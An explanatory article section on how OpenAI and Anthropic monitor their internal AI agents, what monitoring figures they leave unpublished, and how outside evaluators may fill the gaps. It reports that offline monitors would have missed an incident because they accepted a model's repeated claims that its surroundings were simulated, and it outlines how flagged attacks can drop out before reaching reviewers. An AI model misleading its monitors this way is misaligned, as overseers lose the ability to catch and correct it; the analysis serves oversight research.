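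Anthropic also tested its newer safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. The new offline monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is working on the problem. Security analysts in Bono's trial similarly accepted an AI's mistaken "harmless" verdicts. A monitor needs evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as the network logs in OpenAI's layer 3.

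### What the companies have not published

The table shows what each company appears to have made public by early December 2026.

| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internal traffic monitored | Described by type of use | Sampling rates, now partly out of date |
| Cases that reach people | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, before the system expanded | About 50 a week |
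| Share that reviewers judge to be real problems | No | No |
| Real problems that reviewers dismissed | No | "Some cases", without a number |
| Threshold changes and their effects | No | No |
| Share of planted attacks that the monitor flags | No | Yes |
| Share of planted attacks that reach a person | No | No |

The last two rows can differ widely. If a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks and the second stage drops a third of those, only 60% reach a reviewer. The published figure would then overstate how well the whole system performs. Neither company publishes how often reviewers escalate the planted attacks they see, so outsiders can't estimate how many the reviewers would dismiss.

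The companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a model or an attacker could use them. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. That reason seems much weaker for totals, such as the share of reviewed cases that were real. Companies can also withhold too much. Anthropic asked a Claude model to check the draft, and The Next Web reports that the model objected to removing one informative incident entirely and suggested publishing it without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

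Outside evaluators may fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the four incidents. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Apollo Research will see flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened, and METR will examine the monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The evaluators could use their access to check a sample of dismissed alerts and publish how many were real.
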